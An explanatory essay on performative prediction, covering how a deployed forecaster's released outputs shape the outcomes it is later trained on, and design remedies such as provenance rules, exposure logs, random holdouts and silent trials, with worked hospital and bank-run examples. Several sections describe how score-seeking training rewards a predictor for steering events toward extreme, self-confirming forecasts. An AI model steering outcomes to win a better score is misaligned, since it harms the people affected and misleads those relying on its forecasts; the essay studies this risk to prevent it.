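# Keeping a predictor's own influence out of its training labels: provenance rules, exposure logs and random holdouts

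## How a prediction ends up in its own training label

A predictor is a system that outputs probabilities or scores for events whose outcomes are not yet known, such as whether a patient will return to hospital within a month, a borrower will default or a bill will pass. Its operators train it on outcome labels, which are the recorded results of past events, and retrain it as new results come in. This method assumes that the events would have gone the same way without the predictor. That assumption holds for eclipses but often fails for patients, borrowers and legislators, because somebody reads the prediction and acts on it before the event happens.

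A predictor outputs a probability, and its operators release it. The prediction then reaches a person or system able to affect the outcome, directly or through others (an exposure), and that person or system reacts. Someone later records whether the event happened as a label, and the operators retrain on that label, which includes any effect the reaction had. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that estimates a high risk of default for a loan applicant and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the applicant defaults, the prediction looks good in the bank's records, but the label doesn't separate the applicant's original risk from the risk the interest rate added. The field has taken its name for this phenomenon from the paper's title, and calls a prediction performative if it changes the distribution of the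 outcomes it predicts.

A prediction can prevent the outcome it forecasts or help bring it about. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two hospital models. A high readmission score prompts follow-up care, which prevents the readmission. A high mortality score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies.

Several designs try to break the loop by retraining only on clean labels, meaning labels for outcomes that the predictor's output could not have affected.

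### The question in economics

The worry that a prediction can change its own outcome is much older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with authority would set off economic activity that invalidated it, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field. Formal replies came in 1954, from Grunberg and Modigliani on prices, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and from Herbert Simon on election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked whether a public prediction can still come true.

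The outcome can be written as a function of the published forecast, y = R(p), with both between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal y = p somewhere, so at least one published forecast equals the outcome it brings about. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that to find such a forecast, the forecaster would have to know R, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Perdomo (2025) removed most of that difficulty in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* by showing that existing online-learning algorithms can use observed data to find forecasts that match their own outcomes without knowing R, and that R need not be continuous if the forecaster may randomize.

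These results concern whether a forecast can be right after people have read it, but a doctor deciding whether to treat someone usually needs a different number.

### Unread risk and read risk

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) defines two risk functions. Unread risk, f, is the probability of the outcome when no prediction is released. Read risk, g, is the probability when the prediction is released and people act on it. The patient's characteristics and ordinary medical practice determine f, while g also depends on the predictor and changes whenever the predictor does.

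The running example in that paper is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors don't prescribe it to everyone. Some women would get aspirin on other grounds even if nobody read the score, and f includes the effect of that treatment.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues want a risk score to estimate f, because a clinician considering an extra intervention needs to know what would happen under standard practice. A hospital estimating how many beds it will need next month has more use for g. Naive retraining refits the predictor on all recent outcomes without separating exposed cases from unexposed ones. If the predictor is widely used, this amounts to estimating the g that its previous version produced.

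### A self-defeating prediction

How far off can this get? Take a group of patients who all look alike to the model. Without treatment 50% of them suffer the event, and with treatment 10% do. Nobody in this example gets treatment without a score, so f = 0.5. Once the score r is in use, doctors treat each patient with probability r. The event rate is then

0.5(1 − r) + 0.1r = 0.5 − 0.4r,

and a naively retrained model outputs that rate as its next score: r' = 0.5 − 0.4r.

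A perfect model starts at r = 0.50. Doctors treat half the patients, the event rate falls to 0.30, and retraining lowers the score to 0.30. Doctors now treat fewer people, so the rate rises to 0.38. The next rounds give 0.348 and 0.361, and the sequence settles at 0.5/1.4, or about 0.357, so retraining has made an initially correct model wrong.

An ordinary accuracy check won't detect this problem. Among patients with a score of 0.357, 35.7% go on to have the event, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But the score understates the untreated risk by 14 percentage points, so doctors who rely on it treat fewer people than they should under their own rule. Per thousand patients, 357 have the event when doctors use this score, compared with the 300 who would have it if doctors used the correct score of 0.50.

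The two risks come from Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, who give 30% as an example of a stable score. The exact figure depends on how strongly treatment follows the score, and it is 0.357 when the probability of treatment equals the score. They use the case to argue that stability is not a virtue here. This conflicts with the view of Perdomo and colleagues that a decision-maker would want a model that stays optimal on the data it induces, and that retraining is a natural way to reach it. The disagreement is mostly about what the score is for. A score of 0.357 is correct if it only has to match what happens after release, but it is wrong if doctors use it to decide whom to treat, and the 57 additional patients are then the ones harmed.

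*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) covers the general case, in which the next forecast equals a fixed part s plus β times the last forecast. Retraining converges to the limit s/(1 − β) if β is strictly between −1 and 1. Here s is 0.5 and β is −0.4, so each new forecast is 40% as far from the limit as the last one, on the opposite side.

Retraining is not guaranteed to settle. Suppose the doctors treat only patients who score above 0.3. If the model gives every patient a score of 0.5, the doctors treat everyone and the event rate falls to 0.1. Retraining then lowers the score to 0.1, treatment stops, and the rate returns to 0.5. The model alternates between the two values indefinitely. Cutoffs like this are common. Perdomo mentions school counselors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms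 in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes more generally that when predictions strongly affect the data, a single stable model may not exist.

### A self-fulfilling prediction

A forecast can also push the outcome towards itself. Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability p that depositors will run on a certain bank. If it published no forecast, the risk of a run would be f = 0.3. When depositors read the forecast, a low figure calms them and a high one frightens them, so the risk becomes g(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

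Naive retraining from the correct unread figure gives 0.30, 0.34, 0.372, 0.398, climbing towards 0.5, where the published forecast and the resulting risk agree. This time the model ends up 20 points too high. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) has a bank-run example with a curved response and three such self-consistent forecasts, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. With that curve, retraining drifts down to 0.1 from any start below 0.6 and up to 0.9 from any start above it, so the first forecast the newspaper printed would decide whether the bank would probably survive or probably fail.

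So far the only trouble is a wrong estimate. A further one appears when someone rewards the forecaster by score. The usual choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with the result counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster who cannot affect the event gets the best expected score by reporting an honest probability. When the forecast does affect the event, the expected loss in the newspaper example is

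g(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − g(p))p² = 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p).

That expression is largest at p = 0.5, so the only forecast that matches the risk it produces gets the worst score, 0.25. The best score, 0.10, goes to p = 0 and p = 1, even though each misses the resulting risk by ten percentage points. They score better because they make the event more predictable. They also get the same score, although p = 0 nearly prevents the run and p = 1 nearly causes it.

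Scoring the same forecasts on unread outcomes, with the event rate fixed at 0.3 whatever the forecast, changes the picture.

| Forecast p | Read risk g(p) | Expected loss if read | Expected loss if unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.226 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The unread loss is 0.21 + (p − 0.3)². The 0.21 comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and the second term is a penalty for distance from f, the true unread risk of 0.3. Extreme reports now only raise the loss, which is lowest when the forecaster reports f.

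The problem does not depend on the newspaper's invented response function. Perdomo builds a similar case in which forecasts that pass essentially every calibration test have a loss of about 0.25, while forecasts of 0 or 1 have a loss of 0.01. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are situations where the only self-consistent forecast is not the best-scoring one. For a response function drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, with probability one no self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1 gets the best expected score. In their simulations of about 950 random cases with five possible outcomes each, the best-scoring report was on average 0.10 away from the true distribution, measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of probabilities.

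A better scoring rule can partly fix this. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best-scoring report arbitrarily close to a self-consistent one, but the stakes under these rules vary enormously from one probability to another. They also prove that no rule can do this in general for three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) makes more progress on binary questions by adding audits of the forecaster to the model. All of this work is about honest reporting of g. A forecaster that reports g honestly may still be able to choose among several self-consistent forecasts, and the score may favor some of them over others.

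### Two reasons for wanting clean labels

The labels estimate the wrong quantity in both the hospital and newspaper examples, but in the newspaper example the scoring also rewards the predictor for influencing the outcome. Clean labels address both faults, and it helps to distinguish them because an operator can have one without the other.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a predictor can lower its loss. It can fit current conditions better, which they call learning, or move conditions to where prediction is easier, which they call steering. Suppose the newspaper has been printing a 0.5 probability of a run for certain banks, and this causes half of them to suffer runs. On those labels, a candidate model that always outputs 1 has a loss of 0.50, twice that of the incumbent. If the newspaper switches to the candidate, the candidate's loss falls to 0.10 on the outcomes it causes,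 and all of that drop is due to steering.

Naive retraining is unaffected by that fall because it compares candidates on labels that an earlier model has already influenced. It therefore moves toward the self-consistent forecast rather than the extremes. Oesterheld and colleagues show the same for small-step gradient training under suitable conditions. However, a procedure that deploys forecasts and reinforces those that score well is affected by the fall.

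Partly clean labels can cause a small error under naive retraining and a much larger one in a system that seeks the best score. Suppose a bank has a 30% risk of a run, and half of the newspaper's labels come from unread forecasts and half from read ones. Naive retraining on this mixture settles at 0.333, a modest error. But the report with the lowest expected loss on the same mixture is 0, so a system that seeks the best score has an incentive to print that the bank has no risk of a run.

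### Where the designs cut the path

Before a hospital deploys a score, a patient's characteristics affect the outcome through the patient's biology and ordinary care. Deployment adds another route, which Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues draw as an extra path in a causal graph. The characteristics affect the score, someone reads the score, and that reader's action affects the outcome. When the predictor is retrained, that outcome becomes a training label. To keep the predictor's influence out of its training labels, a design must either keep the prediction from anyone who can affect the outcome or keep the affected label out of the training set.

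Provenance rules determine which labels can be used for training, based on the recorded history of exposure to predictions. The simplest rule excludes every question the predictor has already answered in public. Finer rules use an exposure log, which records each released prediction, when and to whom it was released, and which model version made it.

The remaining designs control whether a prediction is released or acted on. In a random holdout, the operators withhold the predictions for randomly chosen cases and train on the outcomes. Where a system acts on its own predictions, as a payment filter does when it blocks a suspicious transaction, the operators can let a random sample of those transactions through to see whether they were fraudulent. A counterfactual oracle is a question-answering AI that is scored only when its answer was erased before anyone read it.

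Other work lets predictions influence the labels and tries to correct for that influence afterwards, for instance by regularized retraining, which adds a penalty that damps the feedback. This approach keeps every label and doesn't withhold predictions from anyone, but it has to model the size and shape of the influence correctly, which is unnecessary when the labels are free of it.

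## Excluding questions the predictor has already answered

The simplest provenance rule excludes a question's outcome from the training set if the predictor, or any earlier version of it, released an answer before the event happened. Operators check this once the outcome is known, and they use every outcome that passes. An answer released after the event doesn't count, because it can't have influenced the outcome.

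Forecasts from earlier versions count because people may still be acting on what they read. Suppose that in January, version 1 of the newspaper's model gave a 60% risk of a run on a certain bank. Depositors ran in March, and the newspaper trained version 3 in April. Version 3 has never produced a forecast for that bank, but the label may still contain the effect of version 1's forecast.

The check also has to match events rather than wording. "Will the bank survive until June?" and "Will depositors run on the bank this spring?" depend on nearly the same facts, so a forecast on either could affect both labels. *AlphaBet* (2026), a project that trains language models to forecast, uses event identifiers to keep its training questions separate from its test questions. Operators could compare similar identifiers with a list of their published forecasts. Where the list has gaps, the safe default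 is to treat the question as answered.

### Four ways to get unread outcomes

| Variant | Labels it admits | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes from before first deployment | Everything that happened before the first release | All later data |
| Questions never asked | New outcomes on questions nobody put to the predictor | The questions people most wanted answered |
| Sealed forecasts | Any question whose forecast stays unread until the outcome | All use of the forecast beforehand |
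| Silent running | Every case in the silent period | The benefit of the score to those cases |

The first variant needs only a date, but its data become outdated. Retraining only on pre-deployment outcomes is close to what Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call the no-update strategy. If the true risk drifts over time, as they assume, the old score keeps some error however many patients the hospital sees. Labels free of the predictor's influence can also fail to show untreated risk. For example, some women in the original data for the pre-eclampsia score may have taken aspirin because their doctors were already worried about them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) also raises the possibility that a model trained only on historical data could still steer outcomes once deployed.

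*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest working example of sealed forecasts. At 20:00 each day, the system collects questions that should resolve the next day. A language model searches the web and gives a probability for each, which the system stores. At 20:30 the following day, the system looks up the outcomes, computes a reward from the squared error and updates the model. It stores the forecasts because it needs the outcomes to compute rewards. To seal them, the operators would also have to stop staff and other programs from reading them in the meantime. Little is lost by sealing a forecast for one day, but a five-year forecast is of little use if nobody can read it for five years.

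Hospitals often run a model silently before launching it. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which ones will need surgery. From August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded its predictions while the clinical team, who could not see them, treated patients as usual. Blinding is especially important here because the label is a clinical decision. A kidney counts as obstructed if the patient had surgery, so if the surgeons had seen the predictions, the predictions could have influenced the labels.

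In the trial, the model's AUROC at first fell from 0.90 on the original data to 0.50 on the new patients. AUROC measures how well a model ranks cases, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the drop came from the file format of the images, and fixing that raised the AUROC to 0.85. The team then added the 523 silently scored kidneys to the original 1,643 and retrained the model, which reached 0.91 on a second silent set of 711. Silent running can therefore supply clean training labels as well as a test.

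It can also run at a fair scale. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a London children's hospital stored predicted lengths of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months without showing them to clinicians. But the clean labels stop once staff start to see the scores. Calling a trial silent also doesn't guarantee that staff never saw the predictions. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines silent evaluation as testing that doesn't affect patient care or the hospital's operations, but it found huge variation in how hospitals conduct these trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Anyone training on another team's silent data should ask who had access to the predictions.

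### Unasked questions are a biased sample

Training only on questions nobody asked doesn't deprive any reader of a forecast, but it can skew the training set because people tend to ask about the things that worry them. Suppose the newspaper's model covers 1,000 banks that are indistinguishable in its input data. Readers have heard rumors about 200 of them and mostly ask about those.

| Banks | Number | Asked about | Not asked about | Unread risk of a run |
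|---|---|---|---|---|
| With rumors | 200 | 150 | 50 | 0.70 |
| Without rumors | 800 | 50 | 750 | 0.20 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 0.30 |

The exclusion rule leaves only the 800 banks nobody asked about for training. On average 185 of them suffer runs, so the model learns a risk of 0.231 and predicts it for every bank. For the 200 banks that readers do ask about, the risk of a run when nobody reads the forecast is 0.575. Every training label is clean, but the forecast for these banks is less than half of what it should be. More labels of the same kind would make the estimate of 0.231 more precise without correcting this error.

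A test on spare clean labels wouldn't reveal the problem. The expected Brier loss on those banks is 0.178, the lowest that any single figure can achieve there. On the banks readers ask about, it would be 0.363 if the forecasts were kept from the readers.

If the rumors are among the model's inputs, it can estimate the two groups separately, and the bias goes away. The estimate for the rumored banks uses 50 labels instead of 200, which doubles its standard error from about 3 percentage points to 6.5. If readers had asked about all 200, that group would have no clean labels, and reweighting could not make up for the missing labels.

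Other exclusions also skew the training sample. Han and colleagues discard a question if they can't retrieve its outcome on the following evening, and over five days this removed an average of 36% of questions. Some of those events were postponed or canceled, so the model learns disproportionately from events that happened on schedule. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) raises the same concern about asking patients to volunteer to go without a risk score. The volunteers would differ from other patients, and the retrained model could be less accurate for groups that seldom volunteer. Random withholding avoids this bias because chance decides which cases go without a prediction.

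### Patients whose doctors saw a score but did not treat them

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues specifically warn hospitals against training on patients whose doctor saw a score and prescribed nothing. A hospital might be tempted to include these patients because it assumes the score made no difference.

Suppose a model can't distinguish between 1,000 patients and gives each a score of 0.50, which is their average untreated risk. Doctors at the bedside can see that 500 of them are frail. The frail patients have an untreated risk of 80%, and the other 500 have a risk of 20%. The doctors treat 400 of the frail patients and 100 of the others. The remaining 100 frail patients and 400 others have 160 events between them, a rate of 32%. Even though none of these patients were treated, their event rate is 18 points below the average untreated risk of all 1,000.

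This is the normal case because, as Chislett and colleagues point out, clinicians combine the score with their own assessment of the patient, which generally includes information the model lacks. If clinicians instead chose by lottery which patients with the same score to treat, the untreated ones would be a fair sample of that group. If they treated everyone above a cutoff, the model would have no untreated patients above it to learn from.

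It is also hard to tell from records whether a patient went untreated. A score might lead to an extra check-up that nobody records, and Chislett and colleagues doubt that anyone could say how much a surgical risk score influenced a particular decision to operate. Dropping every treated patient would also change what the model estimates, because a patient's risk when the doctor hasn't seen the score includes the effect of ordinary treatment. A provenance rule therefore has to exclude the label of any patient whose doctor saw the score, whatever the doctor then did.

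### How developers train language-model forecasters

Developers of language-model forecasters mostly train on events that are already over, because waiting for new ones can take weeks or months. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) used resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Their model wrote several forecasts for each question using information from before a cutoff date, and they trained it to prefer the forecasts closer to the outcome. A follow-up, *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), rewarded a model directly for accuracy. It used more than 110,000 Polymarket events, according to Han and colleagues, who put the training set of the forecasting company Mantic at about 10,000 past questions. Mantic describes its method in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict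 World Events*. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated questions from past news instead.

If the events were over before the model issued its first forecast, the model can't have influenced these labels, though only because the data happened to be old. The filters that developers describe are meant to stop outcomes from leaking into forecasts. For a comparison model, *AlphaBet* used 52,183 questions resolved between August 2025 and February 2026, after checking dates, removing duplicates and filtering out questions that gave away their answers. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let its model search the web while training on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, but only for information published before each question's cutoff. An exposure check would have to catch influence in the other direction,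 from the forecast to the outcome. If a company published a model's forecasts last spring and trains on last spring's questions this winter, the data can pass all these filters and still contain the model's influence.

None of these forecasters is known to check for its own published answers. This could matter most for *FutureWorld*, which retrains daily on the outcomes of its own live forecasts. Its experiment ran for eight days with three small models, so its forecasts probably had little effect on the world. If the same loop were connected to a popular public forecasting service, it would publish forecasts and reinforce the ones that scored well, the arrangement that favored forecasts of 0 and 1 in the bank-run example.

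Outcomes can also feed back into a predictor without changing its weights. In *ForecastCompass* (2026), a language-model agent reviews each resolved question using evidence from after the event and draws a lesson about its original forecast. A provenance rule applied only to weight updates would miss influence that returns through the agent's memory.

Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) leave outcomes out of the reward in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*. They train on unresolved questions, and a second language model grades the forecaster's searching, handling of evidence and reasoning. The grade doesn't depend on what happens, so a forecast can't earn a higher reward by changing the event. In their better variant, this stage of training improved the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 on 229 resolved questions from a public benchmark. Accuracy can evidently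 improve without outcome rewards, but the forecaster now depends on the grader's criteria for good reasoning. When the researchers gave one grade for the whole investigation instead of one for each stage, one of their two training methods left the model worse on Polymarket questions than before training.

### Data frozen for one run at a time

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes fixing the dataset for each training run in advance (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*). Operators may not use the consequences of the resulting predictor's answers in that run, either as data or to choose between candidate models. After the run, they may record those consequences as ordinary observations and add them to a larger dataset for the next one.

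In the paper's notation, a predictor trained on the first n observations releases answers Q̃ₙ, and these answers cannot have caused any of those observations. This condition is easy to meet because the answers come after the data. However, an earlier predictor's answers could still have caused some of the observations.

The newspaper's forecasts could drift even if it freezes the dataset during every training run. Suppose it first trains on unread outcomes and publishes 0.30, and 34% of the banks then suffer runs. If it adds an equal number of these new outcomes to the old ones and trains again, a model that simply averages them gives 0.32. The next two rounds of training give 0.332 and 0.340. The old records slow the climb, but the forecast still approaches 0.5, as it does under naive retraining.

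Bengio and colleagues intend their predictor to treat released answers as interventions in the world, so it might learn how much a published forecast added to the risk rather than only an average. They suggest including small, deliberate cases of performative prediction in the training data to help with this. But to separate the added risk from the rest, the predictor would need data showing which outcomes followed a published forecast. The design requires a source, venue and timestamp for each recorded claim, but those fields don't show whether anyone had read a forecast before the event.

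Under a provenance rule, the operators would check each new observation before adding it to the dataset. If they found that any earlier predictor had released an answer about the event in time to affect it, they would leave the observation out. They could instead keep the observation and mark it as exposed, which saves data but makes the result depend on how well the predictor models its own influence. LawZero argues that the freeze removes a predictor's incentive to influence events, but that is a separate question from whether the freeze keeps predictors' influence out of the labels.

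## Recording who saw which prediction

Operators have to know whether a prediction reached anyone who could have affected the outcome before they can apply a provenance rule. Nobody will remember months later, so they need to record this in an exposure log as each prediction goes out. The newspaper's log might contain this entry.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will depositors run on Northgate Bank by June 30? (event 4417) |
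| Model version | 3 |
| Output | 0.34 |
| Produced | March 2, 06:00 |
| Assigned arm | Release (withholding probability 0.10) |
| Released | March 2, 09:00 |
| Recipients | 12,000 newsletter subscribers |
| Evidence of opening | 4,100 subscribers opened the email |
| Known republication | Radio story, March 3 (last search March 19) |
| Event | Run began March 12 |
| Resolution | Regulator's bulletin, March 20; resolver did not consult the model |

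The training filter is the program that applies the provenance rule. When the label for this bank arrives, the filter looks up event 4417 and collects every model version's forecasts about it. It finds that version 3's forecast came out ten days before the run began, so it bars the label. This decision doesn't depend on how many subscribers opened the email. The output is still worth storing because some methods for learning from exposed outcomes use it as an input.

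If the entry showed that the newspaper had withheld the forecast, the filter would check that no other version had released one, that the search had found no copies, and that the resolver (whoever decided how the question came out) had not consulted the model. It would admit the label if all three conditions held, but treat it as exposed if any field were blank. The filter would therefore treat "Searched on March 19, found nothing" differently from a blank field.

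The filter needs each case's withholding probability because cases can have different ones. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (Bakshy, Eckles and Bernstein, 2014) describes PlanOut, a language Facebook used for its experiments. One example script in the paper gives a new feature to 20% of American users and 5% of everyone else. If a hospital withheld scores from 20% of its low-risk patients and 5% of its high-risk ones, high-risk patients would be underrepresented among the clean labels. Counting each low-risk label 5 times and each high-risk label 20 times restores the balance.

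### Assigned, delivered, opened, acted on

A prediction passes through several stages before it can change anything. In a hospital, a computer first assigns a patient's score to be shown or withheld. The score is delivered when it appears in the patient's record, opened when a doctor looks at it, and acted on when the doctor does something different because of it. The hospital's software can reliably log assignment and delivery, but a click is only rough evidence that somebody read the score, and the records seldom show why a doctor chose a treatment.

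Counting patients as exposed only if a doctor opened their score can bias the training labels, even though an unopened score seems harmless, because doctors choose which scores to open. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 patients who get the same score from its model, and it withholds half of the scores at random. In each half, doctors are worried about 500 patients, whose risk without a score is 70%. The other 500 have a risk of 30%, so the average risk without a score is 50%. Where scores are available, doctors open them for 400 of the patients they are worried about and 100 of the others, and the care that follows halves the risk for those 500 patients.

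| Patients | Number | Events | Event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score withheld | 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 |
| Score released and opened | 500 | 155 | 0.31 |
| Score released, not opened | 500 | 190 | 0.38 |
| All released | 1,000 | 345 | 0.345 |

The patients whose scores were withheld give the right estimate. Adding the 500 patients whose scores nobody opened lowers it to 0.46. The predictor did not influence their labels, but that group is missing most of the patients the doctors were worried about.

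Comparing patients by whether their scores were opened also understates how much the score changes outcomes. The event rate is only 7 points lower among patients with opened scores than among those with unopened ones, but opening the scores lowered those patients' risk from 62% to 31%. An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this mistake by comparing the groups as they were randomly assigned, regardless of what happened afterwards. Here it gives a difference of 15.5 points, which is the effect of making scores available. It does not directly measure the effect of reading one. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) notes that the same kind of comparison for a video feature doesn't show the effect of playing the video.

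The hospital can recover that effect by dividing 15.5 points by one half, the share of scores that doctors opened, which gives the correct 31 points. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the standard estimator. The estimator assumes that an unopened score has no effect, which would be false if a red alert beside the patient's name worried a doctor who never clicked on it.

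Following assignment works less well when doctors see a withheld score. Suppose they obtain the withheld scores of 100 patients they are worried about, and halve those patients' risk as before. If the hospital keeps these patients in the training set, it estimates a risk of 0.465. If it drops them, it loses high-risk patients and estimates 0.478. Both estimates are too low, and the log alone can't fix that. The hospital has to make withheld scores inaccessible, just as the experiments that Deng and colleagues study make the treatment inaccessible to the control group.

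### Logging the withheld cases too

PlanOut logs exposure automatically. The call that returns an experimental setting to a web page also records the user, the experiment and the values assigned. A hospital could do the same by letting its software fetch scores only through a function that writes to the log first, so nobody would have to remember to make an entry.

If the software never fetches a withheld score, the log has no entry for it, and the hospital can't tell which withheld scores would have appeared on a doctor's screen. Advertisers had the same problem identifying which people in a control group would otherwise have seen an ad. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) solves it by running a simulated auction that includes the missing ad and logging each time the ad would have won.

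Their first version works only if the ad platform fully controls delivery. When a website can refuse an ad, the treated group's log contains only the ads that websites accepted, while the control group's log also contains some they would have refused. The improved version runs the simulation for both groups and logs each predicted delivery. Google's implementation recorded more than 100 million of these a day. A hospital could copy this method by computing and logging a score whenever a doctor opens a patient's record, and only then checking whether to show it.

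However, a simulation can't predict whether a user will click. Deng and colleagues consider an invitation to join a new program, which directly affects only the users who accept. The control group isn't invited, so the experimenter can't observe who in it would have accepted. They reweight the control group to resemble the invited users who didn't accept, then compare these two groups to reduce noise in the intention-to-treat estimate.

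Wayfair's *When Assigned Isn't Exposed* describes an easier case. The online retailer added AI-written summaries to the reviews section of its product pages. Both groups had a reviews section, so Wayfair could log which customers in each group reached it. Only about 34% of the customers assigned to see the summaries did so. Across all 4.2 million customers per group, the summaries changed the add-to-cart rate by −0.01%, which was not statistically significant. Among customers who reached the reviews, the summaries raised the rate by a statistically significant 0.20%.

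Wayfair treats the second figure as the real effect and the first as a diluted version of it. Dilution alone would give an overall figure of about 0.07% (34% of 0.20%), but the reported figure is lower. If both kinds of customer add items at similar rates, those who never reached the reviews must have shown a change of about −0.12%, when it should have been zero. This difference may be due to chance. Wayfair's standard procedure includes a test for it, but the company's article doesn't report a result for this experiment.

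Operators can also check the log by counting. Suppose the hospital assigned 10,000 patients evenly, but the log contains 5,000 released cases and 4,700 withheld ones. With n₁ and n₂ entries in the two groups and E₁ and E₂ expected, the chi-squared statistic is

(n₁ − E₁)²/E₁ + (n₂ − E₂)²/E₂ = 150²/4,850 + 150²/4,850 ≈ 9.3.

An imbalance this large would arise by chance about one time in 400. Experimenters call it a sample ratio mismatch, and *How to Measure Your App* (2020) treats it as a sign of selection bias that invalidates any conclusion from the experiment. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) recommends the same test but warns that finding the cause is the hard part. lukasvermeer.nl's *Taxonomy Of Causes* includes software that makes an entry only after a page loads, which misses people who give up on a slow page. The hospital could lose released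 cases in this way if fetching a score slowed down the patient's record. Even a balanced log can be wrong, because the two groups may have lost the same number of entries for different kinds of patient.

### Carrying the mark into stories, prices and labels

The radio story of March 3 reached people who had never subscribed to the newsletter. To catch this kind of exposure, operators have to mark whatever the forecast influenced, and then whatever that influenced in turn. *PROV-DM* (2013), a model from the web standards body W3C for recording where data came from, provides terms for these records. It describes entities, such as a forecast or an article; activities, which use some entities and generate others; and agents, who are responsible for entities and activities.

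PROV treats quotation as a form of derivation, so the operators can record that the radio story derives from the forecast and treat the broadcast as a second release, with its own time and audience.

A market price is harder to classify. Suppose traders read the forecast and sell Northgate's shares, and the price falls. The trading used the forecast and generated the price, but under PROV that isn't enough to make the price a derivation of the forecast. In W3C's example, an artist mixes paint for a picture but never puts it on the canvas, so the picture isn't derived from that paint. Nobody can say which sales the forecast caused, so the cautious choice is to mark every later price of those shares. The mark then passes to any label computed from the price, such as whether the shares closed below $10, and to any bank run that began after depositors saw the price fall.

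The model can also influence a label without influencing the event. Suppose it is unclear whether the withdrawals at Northgate amounted to a run, and the person resolving the question asks the model. The answer comes too late to affect the depositors but can still determine the label that goes into the training set. This is an exception to the rule that answers released after an event don't count, so the log needs to record the time of the event and the time of its resolution separately.

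PROV leaves open how far a mark should travel, because it does not assume that derivation carries along a chain. Moreau (2013), an editor of the standard, told colleagues shortly before its publication that the group had no consensus on whether it does. W3C's companion rules show why a link between activities need not carry along a chain either. Suppose a columnist files a story on Monday, reads the forecast on Tuesday and files another story on Wednesday, all logged as one activity. If a depositor reads only Monday's story, the log links the depositor to the columnist and the columnist to the forecast, but the forecast can't have reached the depositor that way.

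A filter therefore needs its own rule for spreading marks. It could follow PROV's broadest relation, "was influenced by", which most of the others imply, and keep only chains in which each step came after the one before. This would catch every recorded route, but the filter might then mark nearly every label about banks because of one widely read forecast. Operators could stop spreading marks after a fixed number of steps, though they would be guessing how quickly influence fades.

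PROV can also record where the provenance itself came from, using a named set of statements called a bundle. One bundle could hold the entries the release software wrote, and another could list the reprints an intern found by searching the web. A filter could then allow for the intern's list being more likely to have gaps.

### Separating a claim from a fact

The regulator's statement that a run occurred is different from the run itself. *The Case for Scientist AI* describes how LawZero's proposed training data would separate the two. The data would include direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven results as facts. It would include everything else as communication acts, each a record that someone said something, with the speaker, place and time. The predictor would then estimate whether the claim is true.

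In this format, the newspaper's forecast would become "the newspaper's model, version 3, gave a 34% chance of a run on March 2", and the radio story would have its own record. A resolver's verdict would also be recorded as a claim, so a mistaken or model-assisted verdict would not automatically enter the data as fact. Operators could add fields for recipients and for the forecast each story derived from. Bengio and colleagues have so far set requirements for converting raw sources into these records, but have no finished algorithm.

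Their design also has a symbol, "noprediction", for an answer the system doesn't release. The system withholds an answer when it estimates that releasing it would add too much risk of harm. Those questions are a selected group, so not every question with this symbol can be treated as part of a random holdout. An exposure log therefore has to record why the system withheld each prediction.

### Exposure that leaves no entry

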